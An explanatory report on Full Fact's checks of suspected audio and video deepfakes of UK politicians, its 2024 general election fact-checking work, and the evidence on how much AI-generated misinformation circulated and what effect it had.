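# Full Fact on political deepfakes in the UK and the 2024 general election

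## The fake recordings of Keir Starmer and Sadiq Khan, October 2023 to April 2024

Full Fact is a British charity that checks claims by politicians, public institutions and the media, as well as posts that spread widely online. A cross-party group of trustees launched it in 2010, and it now has more than 40 staff, according to Full Fact's *Who we are*. In October and November 2023 it investigated three suspected fakes of two Labour politicians: Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, who became prime minister in July 2024, and Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London. Two of the suspected fakes were audio clips that sounded like secret recordings, and the third was a video promoting an investment scheme.

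Full Fact (2025) explained that its staff decide what to check by weighing how prominent the speaker is, how often a claim recurs, how much harm it could do and whether it is going viral. A checker then tries to contact whoever made the claim, gathers evidence (from at least two sources where possible) and consults outside experts on unfamiliar subjects. A second researcher reviews the article before publication. Full Fact's *How we fact check* describes the same procedure for every claim, whoever makes it. Each published fact check opens with a verdict of one or two sentences in plain words. American sites such as PolitiFact grade claims on a scale, but Full Fact says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it finds such grades reductive in some contexts, because many claims are neither simply true nor simply false.

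Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does require a rating. Outside organisations rate posts on its platforms under its Third-Party Fact-Checking programme, and Full Fact has taken part since January 2019. The current ratings are False, Altered, Partly false, Missing context, Satire and True. Meta's *How fact-checking works* (2025) lists the consequences. Meta attaches a notice to posts rated False or Altered, shows them to far fewer people and warns users who try to share them. Software looks for near-identical copies and adds the notice to those too. Accounts that keep sharing such posts lose reach and can lose the ability to earn money from them. Meta decides the penalties for posts that Full Fact rates. Users can dispute a rating by writing to Full Fact, as explained in its *How we suggest people on Facebook and Instagram correct posts* (2021).

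Full Fact had checked 2,596 cases under the programme by January 2025 (*How our fact checking work with Meta makes a real-world difference*, 2025), but it conceded in its annual report that it could not quantify the effect because Meta does not give it the data (Full Fact, 2025). Full Fact (2026) also described the future of the British fact-checking programme as unclear. Meta has replaced fact-checkers in the United States with community notes, a system in which users add context to one another's posts, and in March 2026 it told a parliamentary committee that it plans to bring the notes to the UK in the long term.

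Full Fact's *How to spot deepfake videos and AI audio* (2023) uses "deepfake" to mean video or audio made with AI tools to mimic a public figure's face or voice at least semi-successfully. Many people also use the word for still images. One way to make a deepfake is voice cloning, in which a program learns from samples of a person's speech and then generates new speech in that voice. A cheapfake needs no AI and is made by cropping, cutting or splicing genuine material, for instance by stitching single words from real speeches into a sentence the speaker never said. A good impersonator can also fake a recording with no editing. All of these may sound alike, so a checker can have strong reasons to think a clip is fake without knowing how it was made.

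### The swearing clip

On Sunday 8 October 2023, as the Labour Party conference opened in Liverpool, a pseudonymous account on X posted audio of what sounded like Starmer abusing a member of his staff. The clip had more than 1.5 million views when Full Fact published its check three days later. Fake political audio was already a worry. Two days before Slovakia's election on 30 September, fake recordings had appeared in which a party leader and a journalist seemed to plot to rig the vote.

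Full Fact noted in *No evidence that audio clip of Keir Starmer supposedly swearing at his staff...* (2023) that the clip contained no names and no identifiable background noise, so nothing in the audio tied it to a room, a date or a person who might have been there.

The account, called "El Borto", dated from January 2023 and had around 3,600 followers. In August, under the name "UK Politics", it had claimed that Starmer said in an interview that he backed the death penalty for the worst crimes. Starmer has long opposed capital punishment and won an award for his work on death penalty cases. When other users asked for a source, the account holder replied "We are the source", and said that footage existed but that posting it might lead to a lawsuit. The next day the account posted what looked like a photograph of a television showing a BBC News report on the remarks. Full Fact found oddities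 in the caption's lettering, and also found that at the time shown on the screen, 1.28pm on 22 August, the BBC News presenters were discussing the growing popularity of chess.

Labour sources called the clip a fake, but they would presumably have done so even if it were real. Two Conservative MPs, Simon Clarke and the security minister, Tom Tugendhat, also called it fake. Their word counts for more because they had no partisan reason to protect Starmer, but neither explained how he knew. Full Fact asked Tugendhat what he based this on and got no reply. The owner of the X account did not respond either.

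Full Fact also looked at analysis from several audio experts, who reached no definite conclusion. Mike Russell, who runs the production firm Music Radio Creative, studied the clip at length and found no AI "glitches", and some of his tests suggested that the recording was real. But he also made extremely realistic samples of Starmer's voice with voice-cloning tools, so a clean test result proved little. "Unfortunately there is no definitive yes/no," he told Full Fact. Full Fact also cited a University College London study, which reported that the latest software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech and that people detected altered audio only 73% of the time.

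Full Fact found "no evidence" that the clip was genuine. It added that AI may have produced it, "but we don't know that for sure", and did not rule out editing or impersonation. This was a cautious reading of the evidence, perhaps more cautious than Full Fact's own view. Its December 2023 guide opens by asking, among other things, whether Starmer really yelled profanities at his staff, and answers "Almost certainly not". The guide later calls the clip "probable deepfake audio".

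The Record, a cybersecurity news site, went further at the time. Its article *UK opposition leader targeted by AI-generated fake audio smear* reported that private and government analysis had debunked the clip as AI-generated. The private analysis came from Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection and whose chief executive, Ben Colman, put the likelihood that the audio was manipulated at 75%. He said the company had worked from a re-encoded copy of a copy, and that it gives probabilities, never a definite answer, because it does not know the truth of the matter. Colman also believed that the creator had added background noise to evade detection, and said the company's system allowed for it. The site wrote only that it "understands" that an official government analysis had confirmed the file to be fake.

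This evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. "Manipulated" can mean spliced as well as AI-generated, a score of 75% leaves considerable room for error, and outsiders cannot check an unpublished analysis from an unnamed source. The Record also reported that the account had once published a post, later deleted, declaring that it was "unequivocally PRO smear tactics" against people who use them and that its owner was among those who lie about Starmer. That post and the invented BBC report are better reasons to disbelieve the clip than the detector's score.

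### The investment video

In mid-November 2023, Full Fact checked a Facebook video in which Starmer seemed to recommend a "new platform" for earning passive income. Text on the video promised up to £40,000 a month from a first payment of £250. This time Full Fact's verdict was "False".

Full Fact traced the footage to Starmer's real New Year address from 2023, which has different audio. The voice in the fake kept putting the currency before the number, as in "pounds 35,000". A native English speaker is unlikely to keep making that mistake, but a program reading "£35,000" aloud from left to right might well make it. The area around the mouth was also smudged. Dominic Lees, who convenes a research network on synthetic media at the University of Reading, had earlier described such smudging as a sign of poor lip-syncing. Full Fact found no trace of the scheme in government announcements or reliable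 reports, and a spokesperson for Starmer confirmed that the video was not genuine.

Almost all of this evidence depends on having something to compare the fake with. The video reused footage that anyone could look up, and the scheme it advertised would have left a public record if it had existed. Neither check works for a private outburst. If someone generated the swearing clip from nothing, there is no original to find, and if Starmer did lose his temper, there would have been no announcement of it. Full Fact's *Keir Starmer is not promoting an investment scheme* (2023) made the same distinction, calling the video a deepfake while repeating that the charity could not say how the audio clips of Starmer and Khan were made. Full Fact later dealt with another Starmer recording, the "I hate Liverpool" clip, in its work on the 2024 election campaign.

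### The Khan audio

A large pro-Palestinian march was due in London on Armistice Day, Saturday 11 November 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had called the march disrespectful, and the home secretary, Suella Braverman, wanted it cancelled. On 9 November a TikTok account named HJB News posted audio of what sounded like Khan in a private conversation. The voice disparaged "Remembrance weekend" with an expletive, suggested holding it a week later and boasted, "I control the Met Police". By the next day several accounts on Facebook and X were sharing it.

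Full Fact's first check of the Khan clip, *No evidence clip of Sadiq Khan supposedly calling for 'Remembrance weekend' to be postponed...*, closely resembled the Starmer check, including the sentence about AI, editing and impersonators, but had somewhat more evidence. The mayor's office called the video fake. The Metropolitan Police said that it featured "artificial audio" and that specialist officers were assessing it. The words also contradicted Khan's public statements from the same days, in which he called the Remembrance commemorations "a hugely important part of our national calendar". Such a contradiction is weak evidence against a supposed leak, since the appeal of a leak is that it reveals what a politician would not say in public.

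The police soon finished their review and concluded that the audio "does not constitute a criminal offence", as the BBC's *Fake audio of Sadiq Khan is not a crime, says Met* reported. HJB News responded on X with "well that's a relief". The police's conclusion fed into later arguments over what the law on political deepfakes should cover.

Khan gave his account early in 2024, in the BBC's *Sadiq Khan says fake AI audio of him nearly led to serious disorder*. He said that the voice "did sound a lot like me" and that the timing could not have been better for anyone who wanted to cause trouble. "We almost had serious disorder," he told the broadcaster. Counter-protesters, some with links to far-right groups, clashed with police on the day, and officers made arrests. The BBC also found that far-right groups had spread the clip and that hateful comments about Khan had spiked. It is much less certain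 how much the audio added to the trouble on the streets. The march was already the subject of a national row, and the BBC identified nobody who joined the counter-protest because of the recording.

The BBC also traced the clip to the account HJB News, which Full Fact had not managed to do, and found no earlier trace of it. The man behind the account, who gave his name only as Henry, denied making the clip and described his output as "news that could be real with a sense of humour". Jeremy Davis, whose X account, with more than 58,000 followers, had helped spread the clip, apologised to Khan but still suspected him of holding similar views.

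On 2 April 2024, a month before the London mayoral election, another excerpt from the recording appeared on TikTok with text calling it "a sackable offence". Facebook users shared it with captions such as "Get this guy out of office in May". This time Full Fact wrote that the recording was "likely to be a deepfake", although its formal verdict was still that there was no evidence the recording was real.

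Two clues from the audio supported the stronger wording. Lees had told Full Fact that unnatural cadences can give away a cloned voice, and the speaker pauses for a long time between "one-million-man" and "Palestinian march". The speaker also abandons a sentence midway, saying that the British public "need to get a grip of I run London". Both clues are weak, because people talking in private also pause in strange places and abandon sentences, and a listener who believed in the leak could take both as signs of authenticity. The better evidence came from outside the recording. The police had called the audio "artificial" in November, while specialist officers were still reviewing it, and had completed their review by April. Khan had called it a deepfake on the record, and the BBC had traced it to a man who more or less admitted that his news need not be true.

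### Why Full Fact did not quote detection software

Full Fact had a policy against running files through a detector and publishing the score, because the tools did not work consistently. It set out this policy in its December 2023 guide and repeated it in the April 2024 check. Russell described testing a tool that rated a cloned voice 98% likely to be artificial. After he added background noise and adjusted the sound frequencies, the tool rated the voice 98% likely to be human. Colman suspected the same trick had been used in the Starmer clip. When a free checker labelled an apparently real photograph from the Israel-Gaza conflict as AI, Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that automated detectors give little explanation of how they reach an answer, and that an image needs a series of tests and some reasoning about the whole.

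Later tests of image detectors support the policy, though they did not cover audio. In 2026, NewsGuard, a company that assesses the reliability of news sources, ran 45 images through five detection tools. For 35 of the images, at least one tool gave a different result from the others.

Full Fact has since begun to use one kind of technical evidence. Its 2025 guide, *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, cited SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google embeds in the output of its own AI products. Checking for a watermark avoids guessing at a file's origin from how it looks or sounds, but it works only for Google's tools and cannot distinguish a wholly generated image from a retouched real one. The Intercept (2026) also got contradictory answers from Google's detector about a single image. Full Fact's *AI detector investigation* then found that the detector applied the label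 "made or edited" with AI to apparently real photographs that politicians had shared, and reported that Google had changed the tool so that it now answers "Unsure" for those images.

### Rating a clip "false" without proof

Full Fact rated the Khan audio False under Meta's fact-checking scheme in both November 2023 and April 2024. In November it cited the lack of evidence that the clip was real and the denial from the mayor's office. In April it cited only the lack of evidence. A False rating brings the scheme's heaviest penalties. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* describes the fact-checkers' priority as "provably false claims", but nobody had proved that the Khan clip was false.

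In 2019, in its first report on Facebook's fact-checking programme, Full Fact asked the company to add an "unsubstantiated" rating for claims that checkers could neither disprove nor find any support for, the Canadian outlet National Observer reported. Both audio clips fit that description almost exactly. Meta's list of ratings still had no such option in 2025.

False was the best fit among the available ratings. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* (2024), which dates from a month after the second Khan check, defines False as content with "no basis in fact" and names fake quotes as an example. Altered covers media that somebody has edited or synthesised, which would not include an impersonator's performance. The Facebook posts claimed that Khan had said these things, so Full Fact could rate the clip without knowing how it was made. There is also a good argument for putting the burden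 of proof on whoever makes the claim. Full Fact's founding principles ask anyone who makes a serious claim in public to back it up. If checkers had to disprove a clip before acting, fakers could more easily avoid a rating by leaving out names, places and dates.

A real leak could be wrongly rated False on similar evidence. Suppose an aide secretly records a genuine outburst and passes it on anonymously. The recording has no background noise to help authenticate it, the politician's office denies it, colleagues call it a deepfake and the experts disagree. On the third day, the evidence would look much like the evidence on the Starmer clip, except that the person who posted that clip had a history of making things up. A False rating would then suppress a true story, and Meta's matching software would add the notice to copies of the recording.

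A lack of proof should count against a recording only to the extent that proof should have emerged by then. A real conversation involves at least one other person, and there is often a longer recording and a journalist willing to vouch for the source. Five months after the Khan audio appeared, none of these had emerged, the police had reviewed the file and called it artificial, and the audio had been traced no further than an account that posted fakes. The April rating was therefore sound, and the evidence for it was stronger than the one-line reason Full Fact gave. Full Fact issued the November rating within days of the audio appearing, while the police were still assessing the file, and relied heavily on the word of the mayor's office. That rating was probably right, but "unsubstantiated" would have been the accurate label at that point.

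## Full Fact's checks during the 2024 general election campaign

On 22 May 2024, seven weeks after Full Fact's second check of the Khan audio, Rishi Sunak called a general election for 4 July. During the six-week campaign, 18 volunteers from partner organisations helped Full Fact's staff look for checkable claims in the press, on social media, in online adverts and in manifestos. According to Full Fact's *General election 2024, fact checked* (2024), they spent more than 450 hours monitoring, and the charity published about 217 verdicts, counting repeats of the same claim. Full Fact also checked nine debates and other television events almost live, and wrote to four parties a total of 14 times about false or misleading claims. After one of these letters, the Green Party corrected a claim about waiting lists in its manifesto.

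### How the AI tools found repeated claims

Full Fact's software covered over 136 million words in 142,909 articles, transcripts and social media posts, far more than its staff could read. One of the tools, for claim matching, searches for sentences that repeat a claim Full Fact has already checked. It uses BERT, a language model from Google, to compare sentences by meaning, so it can detect a claim that a politician has reworded.

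On 3 July Full Fact published the results of a search for repeats of six misleading claims. The tool checked 76,663 Facebook posts that about 1,500 candidates had written between 22 May and 30 June, and it found 311 repeats. Conservative candidates accounted for 188, all repeating the claim that a Labour government would raise taxes on working families by £2,000. Of these posts, 111 appeared after Full Fact had published its check of the figure. Labour candidates accounted for 117 repeats, spread over four claims, including 39 of the claim that Conservative plans would add £4,800 to a mortgage. The other six came from the Scottish National Party.

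Facebook users shared the posts 565 times, which Full Fact said created a potential reach of more than 2.5 million people. The number who saw the claims may have been much lower, since each repeat of a claim averaged fewer than two shares. Full Fact called the results a snapshot because not every candidate campaigns on Facebook.

This tool compares text with text, so it could not have detected a deepfake. If Full Fact had already checked a fake recording and somebody posted a transcript, the tool might match the words, but it could not determine whether the politician had spoken them. Full Fact's accounts of its election work do not mention any tool for detecting synthetic audio or video. The 136 million words are therefore not evidence that deepfakes were rare.

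The tax and mortgage claims took up much more of the campaign than any suspected deepfake. Full Fact's 2025 annual report explained that both were party estimates built on doubtful assumptions. The £2,000 figure came from a Conservative costing of Labour's plans, which assumed that Labour would fill any budget gap with taxes rather than borrowing. Sunak appeared to credit the figure to "independent Treasury officials", who had produced only some of the costings. Labour's £4,800 figure assumed that unfunded Conservative promises would lead to £71 billion of extra borrowing. In one week of campaign broadcasting, Full Fact's tools counted 6,574 mentions of tax, against 933 of climate change, 922 of housing and 777 of crime.

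### The Wes Streeting clips

Two suspect clips targeted Wes Streeting, then Labour's shadow health secretary. On 3 June he appeared on the BBC's *Politics Live*, where the presenter discussed a post from the account of Diane Abbott, a Labour politician who had been in dispute with the party over whether she could stand. In a version of the footage that spread on X, a man's voice says "silly woman".

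Full Fact published *Clip supposedly showing Wes Streeting call Diane Abbott a ‘silly woman’* (2024) the next day. It had compared the clip with the episode on BBC iPlayer, which does not contain the remark, and concluded that the clip had been edited and that the words seemed to have been added artificially. Logically Facts, another fact-checking organisation, reported that the clip had more than 80,000 views and that Streeting's face was not on screen when the words were spoken. Whoever made the clip therefore did not have to match any lip movements, so they did not need AI video and perhaps did not need AI at all.

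The BBC's *Labour’s Wes Streeting among victims of deepfake smear network on X* described a group of accounts that had also spread faked clips of Starmer and of Luke Akehurst, a Labour candidate. Some account holders posted misleading comments under the fakes to make them look real. When one of them asked "is this real?", the original poster replied that they had not seen anything to disprove it. It took several hours for X users to add notes labelling the clips as fakes.

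The second Streeting clip was harder to check and spread much further. One post on X had over 823,000 views by 3 July, the day before the vote. In the clip, someone asks over traffic noise whether Streeting gives a damn about innocent Palestinians getting killed, and someone who sounds like him swears and says he does not. The person who posted it claimed to have met him on the campaign trail and asked why he had taken so long to support a ceasefire, but gave no further details of the meeting.

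Full Fact's *No evidence audio clip supposedly of Wes Streeting comments about Palestinian deaths* (2024) followed the same pattern as the Starmer and Khan checks of 2023. The clip had no identifiable background noise, and the only name in it was "Wes". Streeting called it "obviously fake" and said it was so poor that "shallow fake" would describe it better than deepfake. Labour added nothing, and Full Fact had not managed to speak to the account holder. The verdict was that there was no evidence the clip was genuine and that Streeting had said it was a fake.

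Better evidence came out on polling day. Wood (2024) investigated the account for the news agency PA in *Social media user ‘sworn at by Streeting’ has history of fake videos*, which the Jersey Evening Post also carried. He found that the user had already posted videos that manipulated Streeting's voice. The user had also posted a supposed call to James O'Brien's show on the radio station LBC, but the call is not in the YouTube recording of that day's show. The Streeting clip showed soundwave graphics and subtitles instead of footage of him.

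The account had invented a conversation with a broadcaster, which makes its clip of a conversation with a politician less trustworthy, though none of this proves that the clip was fake. Full Fact had used this kind of evidence against the Starmer swearing clip in 2023, but its article on this clip mentioned only that the account dated from June 2024.

### The "I hate Liverpool" clip

Two days before the Streeting check, Full Fact examined a recording that was almost nine months old. It first appeared during the Labour conference in October 2023, and The Ferret, a Scottish investigative site, reported that it came from the same user as the swearing clip. A voice like Starmer's asks why the party has to hold its conference in Liverpool every year, then swears and says he hates the city. By 1 July 2024, one post of the recording on X had more than 400,000 views.

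Full Fact had very little evidence to work with. In *No evidence old audio clip supposedly of Keir Starmer saying he hates...*, it concluded that there was no evidence the clip was genuine and that AI may have generated it, "though we don't know that for sure". Full Fact rated the clip False for Meta's scheme.

Other fact-checkers were more definite about the same recording. The American site Check Your Fact concluded in *No, Audio Does Not Show Keir Starmer Disparaging Liverpool* (2024) that AI had created it, citing Sky News. Mashishi (2024) consulted experts for Logically Facts in *Starmer Liverpool audio reshared ahead of the U.K. election is likely voice-cloned*. Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, thought the clip "definitely sounds" AI-generated because the tone was stilted and the emphasis did not always fit the meaning. Dominic Lees, whom Full Fact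 had consulted about the earlier fakes, also thought it was a voice clone, and said its maker had cleverly mixed in noise from a conference or similar event.

Mashishi also reported results from two detection tools, which contradicted each other. Deepfake Total, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gave the clip a score of 0.9%, meaning it was probably authentic. Itisaar classified it as fake with a confidence of 0.97 out of 1. Nicolas Müller, one of the researchers behind Deepfake Total, said that background noise can make his tool give wrong results and that its low score did not mean much in this case. The contradiction supports Full Fact's policy of not quoting such scores.

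The evidence that the clip is fake is stronger than the evidence that AI made it, because the clip came from the same unreliable account as the swearing clip. Full Fact's article did not mention the shared source. It said the media had reported at the time that there was no evidence either clip was genuine, but a reader cannot tell from that what the reports were based on.

The clip circulated again in 2025, and Full Fact gave its new check a firmer headline, *Likely AI deepfake supposedly of Keir Starmer saying he hates Liverpool circulating*. This check also carries no date, but other articles place it in spring 2025, most likely April. Full Fact's list of articles about Starmer, which is in date order, puts it later than a check about his Mother's Day posts (Mother's Day fell on 30 March) and earlier than one about a doctored *Daily Mail* front page. Full Fact mentioned that front page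 in a blog post published before its annual report in May.

One post on X had by then collected over 1,700 shares, and a caption on Facebook told people not to vote Labour. The article offered no new evidence of how the recording was made. Its headline was "Likely AI deepfake", but its verdict was still that AI may have created the clip, "though we don't know that for sure". The annual report has a similar inconsistency. In one passage Full Fact wrote that it could not determine whether the clip came from AI, editing or an impersonator. A few pages later, in a call for new laws, it referred to "what appear to be audio deepfakes" of Starmer expressing hatred for Liverpool. "Likely" is defensible, given what Buckley and Lees said, but Full Fact should have explained it and used it in the verdict too.

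The recording circulated again in September 2025, just before another Labour conference in Liverpool. *Debunked Keir Starmer audio reappears ahead of Labour conference in Liverpool* (Full Fact, 2025) reported more than 270,000 views for one post on X and more than 240,000 for one on TikTok. Full Fact again rated the clip False for Meta's scheme. All of Full Fact's view counts for this clip, like the 823,000 views for the Streeting audio, came from X and TikTok, where a rating under Meta's scheme has no effect. When Labour met in Liverpool again in September 2026, Andy Burnham was prime minister (*Andy Burnham's first Labour Party conference speech as PM*, Full Fact, 2026).

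### The Reeves interview and the Sunak photograph

Cheapfakes were easier to check because the original material was available. On 19 June Rachel Reeves, then the shadow chancellor, gave an interview to *BBC Breakfast* by video call from Swindon. The presenter, Sally Nugent, asked about the Institute for Fiscal Studies' comments on Labour's manifesto, and roughly six seconds of silence followed. The Conservative Party posted a clip of the silence on X with the caption "Cat got your tongue, Rachel?" The clip then cut to a screen of computer error messages. Several Conservative candidates shared it.

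Full Fact watched the whole interview for its 25 June check, *Conservatives share clip of Rachel Reeves interview with lag*, and found a lag of several seconds after every question. Nugent had wondered aloud whether the line had gone dead, and Reeves answered the question when she heard it again. The footage in the clip was real, but the clip was deceptive because of where it stopped. Full Fact could name the clip's source, the governing Conservative Party, but could not name the source of any of the suspected audio deepfakes.

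The other prominent cheapfake seems to have started as a joke. An image from the first week of the campaign showed Sunak in front of a Morrisons supermarket sign, with some letters hidden so that it read "moron". Full Fact found that someone had combined two real photographs from a food industry summit in Downing Street on 14 May. The image appeared to come from a discussion forum where people had posted other edited pictures of Sunak. Thousands of people shared it, and some of the captions suggested that they believed it was real. In one post with more than 1,200 shares, a user asked whether his communications team had resigned. Full Fact rated the image as Satire under Meta's scheme because of its apparent origin, although Altered would also have fitted.

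In its annual report, Full Fact concluded that cheapfakes "proved effective in misleading voters". The captions on the Sunak image show that some people were misled, but for the Reeves clip, Full Fact showed only that the party and its candidates had shared it.

### A real candidate mistaken for an AI creation

After the vote, Full Fact dealt with the opposite mistake, in which people took a real candidate for a fake. Mark Matlock had stood for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, in the London constituency of Clapham and Brixton Hill. Social media users thought the photograph on his leaflet looked AI-generated and began to ask whether he existed. One post was shared almost 6,000 times, and a TikTok video with over 200,000 views added that he had not attended any hustings and that none of the other candidates had met him. The speculation grew into a wider rumour that Reform had put up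 fake candidates. Thomas (2024) found this rumour to be wrong in *Did parties field fake candidates in the UK general election?*

On 9 July Full Fact rated the rumour about Matlock "False". It could be this definite because the *Guardian* had confirmed his identity, he had appeared on the television channel GB News, and the Metropolitan Police had reportedly confirmed that he was real. Matlock had missed the count because he had pneumonia. Reform said that a few of its candidates had been on the ballot without campaigning, which helps to explain why people believed the rumour.

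The people who distrusted the photograph were partly right. Matlock told the *Guardian* that the image had been "altered to change my tie and suit". *Private Eye*, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, called it AI-generated and reported Matlock's explanation that he had no real photograph of himself wearing a tie in Reform's turquoise. Full Fact's annual report left this out and attributed the rumour to the fact that he "looked AI-generated". Full Fact had already seen a similar error, when many people claimed that a genuine photograph of Sunak with a group of teenagers had been photoshopped.

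## How much AI misinformation spread, and what it did

The rumour about Mark Matlock spread after months of warnings that AI fakes would disrupt the election. Sam Stockwell, who studies election security at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI, argued that exaggerating that threat helps conspiracy theories to thrive. He made the argument in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, which went to a parliamentary committee in January 2025.

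Full Fact had issued some of the warnings itself. In its April 2024 annual report, Full Fact (2024) called on ministers to overhaul or replace the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law on harmful online content, because of AI. Computer Weekly reported the charity's warning that without urgent action the UK risked "falling behind" in protecting its citizens from false information. Glen Tarman, Full Fact's head of advocacy and policy, told PoliticsHome that "the price of admission has just gone down" for anyone who wanted to make mischief in the election.

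In a YouGov poll that the *Guardian* reported in January 2024, 70% of MPs were concerned that AI-generated content would increase the spread of misinformation and disinformation before the election. *The threat to democracy that wasn't?* (McLoughlin, 2024) cites another YouGov poll, from that May, in which 49% of respondents expected deepfake videos of politicians to have a fair amount or a great deal of impact on the election. The Turing Institute's warning that month was milder. Its researchers had found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023 and thought it had limited impact on particular results, TechInformed reported.

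### Full Fact's verdict in May 2025

In its next annual report, Full Fact concluded that "the deepfake threat was overestimated in 2024" and that the MPs' concerns had proved largely unfounded. It had seen few prominent examples and suggested two reasons: Sunak called the election slightly earlier than many people expected, which left less time to prepare fakes, and a Labour victory looked so certain that there was little to gain from dramatic interference.

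Only the shortage of examples is evidence about how far deepfakes spread. The early date and the foregone result may explain that shortage, but neither would apply to a close election on an expected date. If they were the main reasons, the warnings were not necessarily wrong, and the UK may have been lucky. But British circumstances probably explain only part of what happened, because other countries had a similar experience. Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, found that AI-enabled disinformation campaigns had been less common and less effective than widely expected. Their examples included the United States, where the election date was known years in advance and the result was in doubt.

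Tarman's warning was also more accurate than the word "overestimated" suggests, because he said that fakes had become cheaper to make, which was true however many people made them. Full Fact (2026) again told MPs that sophisticated deepfakes had not defined the campaign.

### The 16 viral cases

The best-known count comes from the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, where Stockwell works. Its researchers followed the British, French and European Parliament elections through June and July 2024 and identified 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024).

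Stockwell described the method as close monitoring of open-source literature. The count of 16 is therefore a minimum, because it includes only fakes that somebody had noticed, attributed to AI and published something about. McLoughlin, a lecturer in digital politics at the University of Liverpool, pointed out that disinformation may also have spread in private groups that researchers struggle to reach. The count is more reliable for public posts, because journalists and fact-checkers are unlikely to miss a fake with hundreds of thousands of views. However, "confirmed" may be too strong a word, because Full Fact could not establish whether AI had produced the most prominent audio clips.

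The centre wrote in The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) that members of the public made most of the viral material, and that many of them said they were joking or trolling. Foreign efforts were clumsier. CopyCop, an operation linked to a Russian disinformation network, used chatbots to rewrite real news stories with a pro-Russian slant. Many of the articles still contained the instructions to the chatbot and attracted little engagement, although Russian influencers shared some with tens of thousands of users.

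McLoughlin's own analysis of the campaign is broadly consistent with this. People most often used AI for satire, memes and images supporting a candidate. In one widely shared video, a fake Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, played the video game Minecraft and blew up Sunak's base. Most of the deceptive items were poorly made financial scams in Facebook adverts. McLoughlin found the fake audio much more convincing than the video. In *Shitposting meets Generative Artificial Intelligence and ‘deep fakes’*, Southern (2024) discussed the Starmer swearing clip as part of the same joking culture ("shitposting" means posting deliberately crude or absurd material to provoke people). Unlike Full Fact, Southern stated as fact that AI had generated the clip.

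### What the surveys measured

The most quoted survey result, that 5.7% of people recalled seeing a political deepfake, comes from *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024). The researchers surveyed 1,403 UK adults between 31 May and 5 June 2024. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. They described six fakes that had circulated online, including the Starmer swearing clip, the Khan audio and an image of Sunak pouring a bad pint, and asked people whether they had come across them. They also listed five that they had invented, such as audio of Starmer admitting that he had used cannabis.

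On average, 9.1% of respondents said they had seen each of the circulated fakes, and 3.5% said they had seen each of the invented ones. Nobody can have seen an invented fake, so the second figure estimates how often people wrongly say they have seen one. The researchers subtracted it from the first to estimate that 5.7% had actually seen each circulated fake (the figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding).

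On average, 5.7% of respondents recalled seeing each of the six viral political deepfakes, but people often quote this figure as the share who recalled any of them. In an essay for Full Fact, Stockwell wrote that only 5.7% of respondents could recall seeing a viral political deepfake. That would be right if the same people had recalled all six. If nobody had recalled more than one, the share would be about 34%. The true share lies somewhere in between.

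In the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Stockwell told MPs that about 6% of voters could recall seeing a specific political deepfake during the election campaign. The figure does not describe the campaign, because the survey ended a month before polling day and its list of deepfakes included neither of the Streeting clips. The researchers also described the Khan audio as the mayor "calling for pro-Palestinian marches", so somebody who remembered it for the insult to Remembrance weekend might not have recognised it.

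The Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, surveyed voters after polling day. According to Full Fact, about a quarter said they had seen or heard a deepfake about the election, and 18% did not know whether they had. Larger shares said they had seen misleading or inaccurate information about the parties' policies (61%) and about candidates (52%).

Ofcom, the communications regulator, found that 60% of people had seen election content they believed was false or misleading, and that 46% were not sure whether they had seen a deepfake. Full Fact described this as a post-election survey in its 2025 report, and said in a later briefing that the 60% had seen such content at least once in the previous week. The campaign lasted six weeks, so the share who saw such content over the whole period could well have been higher.

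These results look contradictory mainly because the surveys asked different questions. Sippy and colleagues asked about specific fakes and corrected for false memories. The Electoral Commission asked about any deepfake related to the election and left respondents to judge what counted. Some may have included an obvious joke, a cheapfake or a news report about a fake, while anyone fooled by a deepfake would not have reported it. When Sippy and colleagues asked a similarly broad question, covering any period, 34.1% said they had come across deepfakes of politicians. Ofcom's 60% is higher still because it covers all kinds of false content, including ordinary party spin, and some respondents probably counted true claims they disliked.

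Full Fact took the 18% and the 46% as signs of public confusion. They may be, but "not sure" is also the sensible answer, since nobody can know whether they have missed a convincing fake.

### Whether deepfakes changed any votes

None of these surveys can show an effect on votes. People may watch a clip without believing it, or believe it and still vote as they had intended. They may also forget the clip but keep a bad impression of the politician, so low recall does not prove that a fake had no influence. To measure an effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not encounter a fake, and ideally know how each group had planned to vote.

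Stockwell said the centre had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated misinformation or disinformation meaningfully affected election results in 2024. The IET reported this more strongly, as a finding that such content "did not meaningfully impact" the results. Stockwell doubted that there had been much effect because there was little AI content compared with false statements from politicians and influencers, and because the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with the message.

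Both reasons are persuasive for the national result, but less so for Streeting's seat, Ilford North. He won it by only 528 votes, so he would have lost if 265 of his voters had switched to the runner-up. His share of the vote had fallen by 20.7 points since 2019, partly because of Gaza, and the fake audio clip about dead Palestinians could have reached former Labour voters who were still undecided. McLoughlin thought its possible impact there deserved further study.

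There is no evidence that the clip affected the vote. Its 823,000 views on X could have come from anywhere in the world, and one person could account for several. Voters also had real reasons to be angry with Labour over Gaza before the clip appeared. Full Fact's point that the result was a foregone conclusion applies to which party would govern, but some constituencies were very close, and nobody seems to have studied the effect of a fake in any of them.

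### Harms apart from votes

Stockwell and Full Fact both argued that deepfakes can do damage without changing an election result, for instance by making people doubt genuine material. The Turing researchers saw users asking under political posts how they could tell whether a clip was real, even after someone had debunked it. These comments show that some people were confused, but not how many, because commenters are a small and unusual part of an audience and some of the comments came from the accounts spreading the fakes. In the survey by Sippy and colleagues, 66.1% of respondents were unsure whether they could spot a deepfake, yet about 70% still trusted online audio and visual content at least somewhat.

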